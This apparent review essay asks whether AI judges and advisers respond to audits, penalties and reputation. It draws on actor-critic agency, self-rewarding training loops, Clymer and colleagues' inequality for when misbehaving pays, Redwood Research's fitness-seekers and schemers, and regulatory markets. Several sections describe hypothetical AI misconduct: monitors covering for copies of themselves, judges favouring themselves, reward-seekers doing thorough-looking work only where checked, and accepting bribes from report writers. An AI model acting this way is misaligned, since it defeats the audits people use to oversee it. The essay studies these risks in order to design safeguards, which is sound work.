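Suppose the actor can write either padded or well-sourced reports, and reader satisfaction gives a reward of 0.3 for padded reports and 0.8 for sourced ones. The critic initially predicts 0.7 for padded reports and 0.6 for sourced ones, so the actor writes a padded report. The reward is 0.3, and the critic scores −0.16. If each correction moves the critic's prediction halfway to the actual reward, its prediction for padded reports falls to 0.5. The actor then switches to a sourced report, which earns 0.8, and the critic's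 prediction for sourced reports rises to 0.7. The pair has found the better kind of report, although the actor only followed the critic's predictions and the critic adjusted them only for accuracy.

The causal test distinguishes the actor from the critic. If readers' tastes change, the critic's predictions change. If the experimenter holds those predictions fixed while tastes change, the actor behaves as before, because it adapts to the critic's predictions rather than to the tastes themselves.

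A critic's accuracy also depends on which actions the actor tries. If the critic had started by predicting 0.2 for sourced reports, the actor would never have written one. The critic's predictions for padded reports would have settled close to 0.3, and it would have scored very well while being badly wrong about sourced reports. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the reports that a judge approved will miss any mistakes the judge made in rejecting others.

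The result of this analysis depends on which parts of a system the analyst counts as agents. Paul Christiano once questioned this style of analysis because a reasonable-looking diagram of the actor-critic design did not treat the actor as an agent. The diagram implied that the system was not trying to influence the world or the reward, which is plainly false of a system that gets better at earning reward. Kenton and colleagues corrected the diagram by showing two agents with different objectives. They also suggested that a coarser diagram, with a single agent that aims for the reward, accurately describes the same system, but they gave no argument for this.

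Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied the argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as one agent if that assumption correctly predicts what the group will do. To make this exact, they compare a detailed model of the parts with a simpler model of the whole. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every change that the analyst allows, changing the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model. They prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the one-step actor-critic system.

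They also show that if every part that makes up a decision has a fixed policy, meaning one that ignores changes in the rest of the system, then under some technical conditions the whole decision cannot belong to an agent in any interesting sense. (They need the qualification "in any interesting sense" because any object counts as an agent if everything satisfies its goal equally.) A frozen judge and a frozen report writer therefore do not become an agent merely by working together, because at least one of them would have to keep adapting.

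In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, Jørgensen and colleagues found that whether a group counts as a single agent is a matter of degree. The citizens voted on pollution levels, and the researchers tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this cut the prediction error by 89% when the median vote decided, but made the predictions 9% worse when a randomly chosen citizen decided. How a system's parts combine therefore affects whether it is useful to say "the system wants X". The same applies to a training process, whose parts include the labels, the evaluator, the report writer and the people who run it.

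Lv and colleagues' judge of research reports is like the critic in an actor-critic system after it has stopped learning. The report writer keeps adapting to the judge's scores, but no later reward corrects them, so the combined system maximises those scores even where they are wrong. Connecting the judge to audits would restore the missing correction.

### Penalties as training signals

If the incentives lie in the training process, a penalty can improve a judge only by affecting a training update. The university can still re-mark reports, keep records and impose consequences, but these help only to the extent that somebody converts them into labels, rewards or a choice of which judge to train further.

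A lot gets lost in the conversion. The size of the penalty is one example. Suppose a right verdict earns reward *a*, a wrong verdict earns a lower reward *b*, and the share of right verdicts in the group is *p*. The formula for the advantage then simplifies to

right verdict: √((1 − p) / p)

wrong verdict: −√(p / (1 − p))

Neither *a* nor *b* appears in the result, so with one right verdict in four, the advantages are 1.73 for the right verdict and −0.58 for each wrong one, whether a wrong verdict earns 0, −1 or −1,000. A fine a thousand times larger would worry any examiner, but it doesn't change the update here. In methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, a larger penalty does change the update, but only by making the same kind of correction bigger.

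Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts when training their smaller judge. The resulting judge did slightly worse overall. Three of six benchmark scores fell by 0.3 points or less, JudgeBench rose by 2.9, RM-Bench fell by 2.6 and FollowBenchEval fell by 6.3. According to the formula, a penalty on every wrong verdict should have changed nothing. The differences might be chance variation between two training runs, or they might come from attempts that ended without a usable verdict and so received a third reward value. The experiment does not support the idea that a judge needs penalties as well as rewards.

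The size of a penalty begins to matter when the judge can also decline to give a verdict. Suppose declining earns 0, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses *k*. A verdict is then worth giving only if its probability of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A developer can therefore use the penalty to set how cautious the judge is, provided that training gives the judge the option to decline.

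Reputation can also affect training when developers choose which judge to keep. Whitehouse and colleagues kept the version with the best RewardBench score, so its performance on a public test determined which weights other people would use. If developers repeatedly build new judges on the ones with the best records, judges that do well on the record will become more common, even if no judge has ever had information about its own record. This selection is slow because it involves one decision per release instead of thousands per day. It also favours whatever the record measures, so a benchmark that favours long answers would make that bias more common among judges.

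Delay and identity matter less for AI judges than for people. If an audit takes six months, the judge that gave the verdict may no longer exist, but the audit still yields a report with a corrected label. The developer can give that report to the current judge, sample new verdicts and reward the correct ones. When human staff are reviewed section by section, by contrast, a finding about someone who has left improves nobody's work unless their colleagues hear about it.

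A drawback of turning audits into rewards is that the training process then adapts to the auditors. Kenton and colleagues make this point with recommendation systems, which may push users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. But if developers fit that model to data from past users, changes in how people respond to recommendations will change the model and therefore the recommendations, so the system will still adapt to its influence on people. Similarly, if confident writing sways the senior colleague who re-marks reports, her labels will teach the judge to reward confidence, and the report writer will learn to write more confidently. A judge that never saw her labels would at least not learn her particular weaknesses.

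### Judges that supply their own training data

Some systems use the judge's own verdicts as the training signal. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced the best-known of these. A model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the updated model repeated these steps. The researchers reported that over three rounds the model's answers and judging both improved, though its answers also more than doubled in length.

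A verdict now affects the judge that gave it by changing the weights of the next version, so this seems a difficult case for the view. But the weights are fixed at the moment of judging. If the developers secretly reversed the procedure and trained the model towards its lowest-scoring answers, the current version would still give exactly the same scores, so it fails the causal test. The procedure also doesn't reward verdicts for their effect on later versions, since the training pairs consist of answers and any improvement in judging is a by-product.

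But a habit can sustain itself without anyone intending it, as long as the updates it causes leave it in place. A judge that favors long answers trains the next version to write longer ones, and no outside label corrects this. After many rounds, the surviving judge might seem to be defending its own standards, although no version ever planned ahead. Kenton and colleagues exclude one such case by assumption, in which an agent gains from its policy's effect on how others choose theirs, and they leave open which systems would learn to exploit that effect.

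Later research has shown how much these loops depend on an outside check. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that progress levelled off quickly because the procedure concentrated on answers and neglected judging. They therefore had the model judge its own judgments as well. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a different closed loop, in which a model was rewarded when its answer to a mathematics problem agreed with the majority of its own answers. The model improved at first, but its performance collapsed with longer training because it could earn the reward more easily by giving consistent answers than by giving correct ones.

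J1 also learns from its own verdicts, but the label is set before the judge evaluates the case, so five attempts that share a mistake earn no reward. In a self-rewarding loop, the model's mistaken verdict becomes the reward it trains on. By the causal test, such a loop is at most an agent that pursues its own scores. A reader's complaint can't affect it until a developer turns the complaint into a label, so a few independent audits are much more valuable to a closed loop than to a judge that already trains on outside labels.

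### Adapting without an update

Language models are a harder case for the view, because they can adapt without any change to their weights. A model given a few examples of a new task in its prompt will often do it correctly. A developer could likewise show a judge the results of fifty past audits, or tell it that reports with unchecked citations will now count against it. If its verdicts then change in a sensible way, a penalty has worked without being used to update its weights.

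One reply is that the judge's policy hasn't changed, because the same weights turn the same text into the same verdict and the notice about citations is just more text. That is true, but a similar description fits people. What an examiner does on hearing about an audit depends on the state of her brain and on what she hears. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually change their behaviour when suitably informed that its consequences have changed, and they mention ordinary language as an easy way to inform them. If a sentence can inform the examiner, it is hard to see why the same sentence could only be an input to the judge. Kenton and colleagues also say that the modeller's choice of variables decides what counts as an agent. Here, a modeller will find a fixed policy if she treats the notice as part of each case, but may find one that adapts if she treats it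 as news about the world.

The causal test can still help separate a real response to consequences from sensitivity to cues. Reversing the stated consequences is not enough, because a judge might reverse its marks if it takes the notice as an instruction about how to mark. A stricter check, based on the experimenter's random handing out of cheese, could use two notices. The first would state that marks that turn out too high will count against the judge. The second would add that a technician will delete this particular mark before anyone sees it. A judge that adapts to consequences should mark lower after the first notice and about the same as usual after the second, because a deleted mark can't lead to a penalty.

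If a judge passes, people who hold this view have to give up the claim that penalties work only through updates. They can keep much of the explanation, because the weights that make a judge respond to notices came from training, and what training rewarded will affect which notices work. They can also point out that the judge's adaptation ends with the prompt, whereas the mouse carries what it learns from one trial to the next.

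Training on verdicts, as in J1, creates no particular pressure for or against sensitivity to consequences. In their prompt, Whitehouse and colleagues told the judge to be objective and to ignore the order and length of the answers, but not what would follow from its verdict. Because no consequences were stated, a judge that would have responded to them earned the same rewards as one that would have ignored them. Any sensitivity to consequences that such a judge shows would probably come from the earlier training of the model it started from, which included a lot of text about people who respond to consequences.

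## The view that trained evaluators can have preferences of their own

People who hold this view think that some trained evaluators have preferences, or soon will, and that a developer can give them a reason to judge carefully, much as a university does with its examiners. The evaluator would only have to know about the penalty for poor judging and want to avoid it. If an evaluator with fixed weights changed its scores sensibly when told of an audit, a developer could influence it without retraining it.

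### What keeps a regulator honest

Clymer and colleagues develop this idea in the appendices to *Safety Cases*. They imagine a future in which AI systems are too complex for people to assess, and a regulator asks an AI adviser whether another AI system is safe to release. The adviser is an evaluator whose errors could be catastrophic, and it might lie if it would gain from helping the system it is assessing.

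Human regulators could do the same in return for a bribe or under a threat. Clymer and colleagues surveyed thirty people, and 17% said they would not report a misbehaving AI system that threatened to make them suffer later. Two said they would break into an office to help a powerful AI system steal a thumb drive. Society trusts regulators anyway, and Clymer and colleagues argue that this is mainly because of the regulators' incentives and less because of their values.

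They name three sources of these incentives and propose an AI counterpart for each. One source is accountability, since regulators' mistakes often come to light later and are punished, and their good decisions are often rewarded. The AI counterpart is a retrospective performance review, in which the developer keeps the adviser's weights and memory and rewards or penalises that same adviser once it is clear whether its advice was good.

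Regulators also have more to lose than to gain by helping an AI system seize power, because they could lose their freedom or their lives. An AI adviser could have a comparable stake if its developer trained it to care about a score, set the score high by default, and dropped it to the minimum after catching the adviser colluding.

The last source is that a regulator's goals, such as ending poverty or getting rich, have little in common with those of a misbehaving AI system, so the two have no shared project. A developer could likewise train advisers to have goals unrelated to those of the systems they assess. Using one model both to write reports and to judge them probably gives the writer and the judge related goals.

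### The price of misbehaving

Clymer and colleagues express the condition for good behaviour as an inequality. Behaving well must be worth more to the system than the gamble of misbehaving, in which the developer may or may not catch it:

U(default) > U(unacceptable) × (1 − P(caught)) + U(caught) × P(caught)

U is how much the system values an outcome, and P is a probability. "Default" is what happens if the system behaves, "unacceptable" is successful misbehaviour, and "caught" is misbehaviour that the developer stops. The developer can make behaving more rewarding, catch more misbehaviour, punish it more harshly or reduce what the system gains from it. Clymer and colleagues compare these options to the ways a government can reduce crime.

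Their worked example is a system trained to maximise a number it can see, for instance in the corner of its visual field. The number is 0.9 by default and can rise towards 1 if the system does its task well. It falls to 0 if the developer catches the system misbehaving. Successful misbehaviour can bring at most 1, so good behaviour pays when

0.9 > 1 × (1 − P(caught)) + 0 × P(caught)

which means that P(caught) must exceed 0.1. Misbehaviour pays only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. At 5% the gamble is worth 0.95, and the system should take it. At 20% it is worth 0.80.

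If a judge of research reports had preferences like these, random audits would work on it as they do on the examiner. If skimming counts as misbehaviour and an audit always exposes it, re-marking slightly more than 10% of the reports would make the judge careful with all of them. If audits exposed only half of the skimming, the university would have to re-mark more than 20%. With a default of 0.99, re-marking a little over 1% would be enough even for a judge that stood to gain the full 1 by skimming, but the difference between adequate and excellent marking would then be worth only 0.01 to the judge.

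A more recent proposal deliberately accepts a similar trade-off. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests giving a model nearly everything it wants that is easy to provide, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers, plus a small bonus for good work. To find the right amount, the developer offers the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of the easily provided thing it wants most, and adjusts the payment until the model is roughly indifferent.

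This proposal makes less of the model's reward depend on its work, whereas universities that want careful marking usually make more of an examiner's pay depend on it. The reasoning is that checks on difficult work miss a lot, so a model with a strong preference for high scores will put its effort into impressing the checker. If most of its preferences are already satisfied, any real motivation to help can guide its work. Redwood Research concedes that the model might instead put in less effort, or that satisfying its modest preferences might leave more dangerous ones to control its behavior.

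All of this assumes, as Clymer and colleagues state, that the system can appropriately be described as having preferences. They mean only that it behaves approximately as if it were maximising expected utility, and make no claim about consciousness or inner workings. They expect the description to fit the most dangerous AI systems, because a system that intelligently pursues a bad outcome shows that it prefers that outcome. An ordinary judge that overrates long reports does not show such a preference, so its developer would not know what value to assign to U(caught), or whether assigning one makes sense.

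Clymer and colleagues rate the argument from AI advisers' incentives strong on practicality, because it needs no further research, but weak on maximum strength. Even at its best, it would give a regulator little confidence that an adviser was truthful, because it is hard to be sure that anyone has modelled the adviser's motives correctly.

Redwood Research describes an informal attempt to find out what one model wants. The experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.6 an easy history question and offered it either a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one conversation it picked the donation, but the offer had mistakenly made the donation at least as good as the alternative, so the choice reveals little. In the other it rejected both options. Its reasoning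 suggested that it thought it should not have such preferences, which would give it a motive to deny them. Two conversations with a general chat model cannot settle whether evaluators have preferences, but they show how awkward it is to ask a model about them.

### Reviewing a verdict years later

A stored adviser can still receive whatever it has earned when its mistakes come to light years later. But the prospect of that reward can influence its advice only if the adviser cares about the reward when it gives the advice.

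Clymer and colleagues' visible-number example shows how easily retrospective reviews can fail as an incentive. For concreteness, they assume a system that cares only about its next reward. A review in five years would not influence that system, so a developer who wants to use retrospective reviews needs an adviser that cares about the distant future. Such an adviser may also have other long-term plans, which are more dangerous.

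Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to get long-term forecasts from a model that cares only about the near future. The developer repeatedly asks the model for a forecast, rewards each forecast for how closely it matches the next, and rewards the last for how closely it matches what happened. For example, a judge could predict in January the result of a December audit of a report. Its January prediction would earn more reward the closer it was to its February prediction, and so on until December, when the audit's result would determine the reward. The judge would never have to care about anything more than a month away. The audit has to take place, because otherwise the predictions would be checked only against one another.

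Another possibility is to pay the adviser later. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that they would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In its main example, having *w* dollars is worth

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

to the AI. The value never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes, so even taking over the world is worth only a little more to it than a modest fortune.

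Suppose such an AI does research on AI safety that nobody can yet evaluate. It could sabotage the work, which would give it a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, or do it properly in exchange for a promised payment of *x* dollars. It puts the chance that its developers will keep the promise at only 51%. Doing the work properly is the better choice when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which requires about $394. If the payment arrives five years later and the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, the promise has to be about $633. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half of the universe's resources, even if it trusted the developers completely.

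The opposite problem, too much risk aversion, is more relevant to judges, since they are more likely to cheat in small ways than to try to seize power. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a 51% chance of $394. A judge with similar preferences would take any shortcut it was nearly certain to get away with.

It is also unclear who should receive the payment. Many copies of a judge can run on the same weights, and a copy may or may not care what happens to the others. If all of them care equally about each other, paying one is enough. If each cares only about itself, the developer has to pay them all, and *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends doing that to be safe, at a minimum cost of about ten cents a day per copy. The same problem affects retrospective reviews, because rewarding the stored weights does not motivate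 the copy that gave the verdict unless that copy cares about the weights.

The evaluator also has to believe the promise. A human examiner can ask former colleagues whether the university paid them, but a developer controls nearly everything its AI evaluator reads, and researchers often make false offers to models in experiments. *Risk-Averse AIs* lists remedies that include keeping every promise for years and setting aside a channel in which nobody ever makes a false offer.

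### How training could produce a preference

Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal leaves open what the network ends up with. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict this. In their account, training selects among "cognitive patterns", meaning anything in the network that drives its behaviour, such as a habit or a goal. Training reinforces a pattern that leads to well-rewarded actions, and a pattern that it keeps reinforcing goes on to influence the finished model. Predicting which patterns will last therefore means estimating how far each pattern's own actions during training would cause training to keep it.

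Three kinds of pattern do equally well by this standard, because they produce the same behaviour in training and so earn the same rewards. A fitness-seeker wants to be kept, or wants something that leads directly to being kept, such as reward. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and tries to be kept only because that will help it get there. A kludge is a bundle of habits and smaller aims that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. Turner expects training to leave roughly this kind of pattern.

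Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives reasons to take the first kind seriously. A single goal such as "score well" applies to every task, so every task can reinforce it. A schemer's goal also applies to every task, but the schemer must also track why it wants to score well and when it should stop. Because it never needs to stop during training, training might remove that extra reasoning and turn the schemer into a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research considers this plausible but far from certain.

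This argument fits some evaluators better than others. A judge trained only to pick the better of two answers has one kind of task, and a few habits might be enough for nearly all of it. A general model trained by reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and many other tasks before being used as a judge has had more opportunity to acquire a goal that works across all of them. Small reward models are the least likely to have acquired such a goal.

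Fitness-seekers also differ in how far ahead they look. One kind wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ the discount factor. The value of the examiner's good record is a similar sum, but it covers the rest of her career, whereas this one stops at the end of the episode. If a judge marks one report per episode, the sum excludes anything that happens to its reputation afterwards. A third kind of fitness-seeker has a preference for being the model that people use, whether or not that brings reward.

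A reward-seeking judge's behavior is hard to predict once its weights are frozen and no more rewards are coming. According to Redwood Research, it might act as though it were still in training, on the chance that it is, or it might fall back on whatever other motives it has. Only the first case gives an obvious reason to expect a warning about audits to affect its behavior.

### Three judges with the same training record

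Suppose three judges earned identical rewards in training, where the labels were always right. The first wants to mark accurately, the second wants to agree with whoever checks it, and the third wants to stay in use. The university uses all three to mark reports. A senior colleague re-marks one report in twenty, chosen at random, without ever opening the sources. The university publishes each judge's rate of agreement with her and retires the judges that do badly. Each judge then receives a well-written report that relies on an invented study.

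The judge that wants accuracy gives the report a low mark. The threat of retirement doesn't add to its motivation, and if the colleague re-marks this report, the judge's record suffers because it was right. It could still learn from past audits if somebody put them in its prompt, but it would treat them as information about its errors.

A judge that wants to agree with the checker predicts that she will give a high mark, so it gives one too. It responds well to accountability, since she might re-mark any report. Once it learns that she has started opening the sources, it will mark down reports that cite invented studies. But the published record has little effect on it, because it cares only about each agreement as it comes.

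The judge that wants to stay in use also gives a high mark, but, like the examiner, it cares about its record as a means of keeping its position. It is the only one of the three on which a reputation safeguard works as intended. It also has motives that the others lack. If the university asks it to compare its own work with a possible replacement's, it has a reason to favour itself. And if it notices a serious fault in another copy of itself, it may keep quiet, because a scandal could lead the university to retire every copy.

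Redwood Research raises that last worry about monitors, which are evaluators that watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A monitor that seeks only its own reward has no reason to protect a copy of itself, since covering up for the copy risks a low reward and gains the monitor nothing. A monitor that wants to remain in use might let the copy's misbehaviour pass. Clymer and colleagues suggest an "AI police force" whose members receive rewards for reports of misbehaviour that they can back up and penalties for reports that they can't. Reward-seeking monitors would suit this arrangement, but only if people can tell true accusations from false ones. A monitor that notices an attack too subtle for its developers to recognise has no reason to expect a reward for reporting it.

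### Telling the judges apart

A developer cannot learn from the training record which of the three judges she has, because the record is the same for all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Defining preference by behaviour does not help, because a history of correct verdicts fits a preference for accuracy and a preference for approval equally well. Clymer and colleagues' inequality gives a definite answer only once someone has worked out what the system values.

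She could look for cases where the motives lead to different verdicts. Redwood Research suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training and using them only for testing. In the university's case, an expert could check the sources of a few hundred reports and see whether the judge agrees with the expert or with the busy colleague. A judge that agrees with the colleague might want the colleague's approval. But it might also have learned the colleague's habits, or be unable to recognise an invented study, so the test could show that the judge is faulty but not what its motive is.

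Redwood Research also describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in a sealed-off environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers won't use it afterward. A model that wants to stay in use should leave the reward alone, as should one that wants to be accurate. The test can therefore identify some reward-seekers, but it can't distinguish a trustworthy judge from one that hides its motives to stay in use. It also fails if the model suspects a trick, as it reasonably might.

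Reputation safeguards could make the problem worse. Each time the university retires a judge that it has caught misbehaving, judges that never misbehave and judges that avoid getting caught both become a larger share of those left. Redwood Research fears this outcome if developers keep training against whatever misbehaviour they notice, because a model that seeks to be kept by any means is the hardest kind to remove through selection. In practice most models probably have a mixture of motives, so a developer's judge may partly resemble each kind.

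### Incentives from other people

Even if a developer knew that her judge responded to incentives, other people and models could offer it incentives too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that when developers can satisfy a model with small rewards, others can easily win it over as well. A judge is especially exposed because it reads the report it marks. The report's writer could promise it a reward for a high mark, and if the promise worked, reinforcement learning would train the writer to make more of them.

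The person offering the incentive may not need to contact the model. Someone who expects to be in power later could reward past behaviour then, and a model that foresees this might act to earn the reward. Keeping an adviser's weights for later review makes this easier, because whoever controls the weights can carry out the review. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest destroying the weights and memory if human institutions are about to lose control. They also describe a threat in which a hostile AI tells the adviser that it will simulate millions of copies of the adviser in exactly its present situation and punish those that disobey. The adviser then can't be sure it isn't one of the copies. This possibility is one of their reasons for rating the incentive argument as weak.

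*Risk-Averse AIs* replies that a risk-averse model would usually trust its developers more than an outsider, because the outsider's offer might be a test and the outsider might never pay. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the developers have a good record of paying. Redwood Research suggests training copies of a model in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people. Only the copy trained on the developers' own reward function would be deployed, in the hope that it had learned to respond only to its developers' incentives.

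A developer can also create bad incentives by accident. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to do well only where somebody might check, which on hard questions can mean work that looks thorough but isn't. A judge of research reports that responds to incentives will therefore be only as careful as its checkers. But it would also be easier to correct. If its developers have always been honest about what they reward, telling it in the prompt that auditors will open every source next time might be enough to change its marking, whereas a judge that acts from habit would need retraining.

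## The view that safeguards should act on the people and firms behind the evaluator

People who hold this view would apply reputation and accountability to whoever builds, sells or runs the evaluator, and would leave the model itself to testing and training. They argue that a bad record can only deter something that will still exist when the record has consequences. The company selling an evaluator has contracts to lose, managers who read audit results, and owners who will still own it next year. This approach doesn't require deciding whether the model has preferences, because a university that can't tell can still be fairly sure that the company wants to stay in business.

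### What a model's record attaches to

Suppose an audit in March finds that an AI evaluator gave a high score to a report built on an invented study. The run that produced the score ended once it was given. The evaluator was running as 500 copies with the same weights when it scored the report, and only one of them saw it. None of the copies will remember the case, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights and the next one starts afresh. By June, the seller may have replaced the weights and kept the product name.

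For the human examiner, a record does two jobs. It tells the university how good she is, and it gives her something to protect. With a judge the two jobs come apart, and copying actually helps with the first. If the copies mark 20,000 reports in a day and the university re-marks 5% of them, it has 1,000 audited verdicts by evening. If 100 are wrong, it knows that the error rate is about 10%, give or take two points. An examiner who marks 100 reports a year would need 200 years to build up as many audits. (The estimate holds only for the same weights with the same instructions. A customer who writes a different rubric has, in effect, a different evaluator.)

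The university could give the judge a memory by adding a file of its past mistakes to every prompt. But the university owns the file and can give it to any model. If it switches to a rival's judge and forgets to change the file, the new judge's prompts will describe errors it never made as its own. Unlike with people, someone has to decide which past belongs to which judge, and that is usually the operator.

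New versions cause the most trouble in practice. A seller can answer a bad audit by saying that it concerned version 3 and that version 4 fixes the problem. This may well be true, but if records are kept by version, a seller who releases often enough never has a current product with a bad record. Version 3's record is weak evidence about version 4's weights but good evidence about how carefully the company tests what it sells, so it makes sense to keep the record on the company.

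### Switching judges

When a university dismisses a careless examiner, it also warns her colleagues, but dropping an AI judge has no such effect on other judges. Suppose audits find errors in 12% of judge A's verdicts and 8% of judge B's. If those figures are right, switching from A to B cuts the university's errors by a third. The switch doesn't change either judge's weights, so the next customer who uses A will still get errors in 12% of verdicts. The university gets better results only because it has selected a better tool, as it would by choosing a more accurate thermometer.

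Selection of this kind needs good data and real alternatives. With 100 audited reports for each judge, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Two products may also run on the same underlying model, in which case switching suppliers would leave the university with most of the same errors.

The seller of A, by contrast, has lost a customer and knows why. Repeated dealing gives the seller a reason to be careful, as it does the examiner, but the seller has little to fear if its buyers never audit or if it expects to sell the business soon.

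However, the seller may be more than one firm. One company trains a general model and can change its weights. Another adds a rubric, sells the model as a judge, and can change its instructions. The university decides which reports to trust it with and sees its mistakes. Penalizing only one of them will do little unless their contracts pass some of the penalty on to the others.

### Paying regulators to be careful

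Paying a private regulator is similar to paying a company that sells AI evaluators, because a private regulator's product is a verdict. In a regulatory market, a proposal by Clark and Hadfield, the government sets targets, and AI companies must hire one of several competing private regulators to show that they meet them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to ask which payments would make these regulators do their job.

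In their model, AI companies race to bring out a new capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A careful regulator pays 1 for them and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a lax one pays nothing and catches nobody. A company that is caught has to slow down. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before choosing how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when the regulator is careful.

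The government can't see how careful a regulator is, so a flat fee would be useless: the lax ones would collect it and save the cost of the tools. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A "bounty" pays the regulator for unsafe companies that it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, and the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, which they use in their main example, their formulas give the regulators these expected profits:

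| What the companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it is where the regulator's choice determines what the companies do. Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters the companies from misbehaving, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. A lax regulator does better by doing nothing. Under the vigilant scheme, the careful regulator keeps its payment because it missed nothing, while the lax one has to return its payment.

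Raising the bounty above 1.2 would not fix this, because a bounty pays for catching misconduct and a good regulator mostly prevents it. With a bounty of 2, a careful regulator would make 0.2 from companies that were always unsafe. But once the companies noticed and behaved, that income would stop and the regulator would be back at −1.

For the vigilant payment, Bova and colleagues derive the minimum that makes care worthwhile when the companies respond to it:

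payment > (cost of being careful) / (1 − q²)

where q is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. If q is 0, the payment must exceed 1. If lax regulators catch half of the unsafe companies, it must exceed 1.33, because they then get to keep some of the money without having earned it.

They also ran the model with 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, the market settled into lax regulation and unsafe companies. Under vigilant payments, careful regulators became common but never universal, because once companies are habitually safe, a lax regulator makes 1.2 and a careful one 0.2 (top row of the table). Regulators then become lax, and unsafe behaviour returns. Raising the payment keeps more regulators careful, but it also keeps them policing cases where the risk is so low that society would benefit more from speed.

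A company that sells judges of research reports faces the same problem. If its judge opens every source, a report writer trained on the scores will learn to cite real ones, and the judge will eventually find few invented sources. A customer who pays for each one found, or who rates the judge by how many it finds, would then conclude that the expensive checking is pointless. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can accidentally act as a bounty if regulators earn trust ratings by reporting the most unsafe behaviour and those ratings bring them future work. Bounties also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations, and a judge's threshold for flagging a source is easy to change.

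This result comes from a model, without data from a real market, and it assumes that the government can later find out what the regulator missed. That may be possible for an unsafe product, since accidents happen in public. But a misleading research report often goes unnoticed, and then the lax seller keeps its payment. Tying payment for judges to vigilance would therefore depend on audits that can find errors nobody has complained about.

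### A standard for what AI systems assert

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) discuss the responsibility of firms in *Truthful AI*, a paper on how society should limit false statements by AI systems. A company's employees lie less than they might, partly because a court can hold them personally liable. AI systems cannot be held responsible in the same way, so Evans and colleagues see a vital role for rules on indirect responsibility, which determine who is responsible when an AI system says something false.

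Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement counts as one if it was too likely to be false and AI systems of its time should have been able to tell. The standard doesn't depend on whether the system meant to deceive or on what it believed. They avoid a test of belief partly because it is hard to say what an AI system believes, and partly because rewarding a convenient falsehood could produce a system that sincerely believes it. They also avoid a test of damage, because tracing the harm from a single statement is slow and expensive. The minimum standard can rise as systems improve.

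Certification bodies would apply it by assessing whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would apply it by ruling on particular statements that somebody has challenged. The industry could set up these bodies itself, or the law could impose them.

Adjudication suits some evaluators much better than others. If a judge writes that every citation in a report supports the sentence it is attached to, an adjudicator can open the sources and, if a study turns out to be invented, ask whether other current judges would have noticed. A bare score of 7 out of 10 is hardly a statement that could be false. A seller who feared adjudication might therefore prefer a judge that gives scores without reasons, so a certifier would need to insist on reasons that somebody can check.

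Evans and colleagues worry more about the adjudicators, whom political interests could capture and use for censorship or propaganda. They also expect automated evaluation to make compliance cheaper to check. It plausibly will, but it also adds AI evaluators at the top of the system, and someone has to be accountable for those too.

### What the 2026 laws require

Two American states now have laws that put duties on developers and auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, places its audit duty on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety and transparency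 rules. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but not a yearly audit of this kind.

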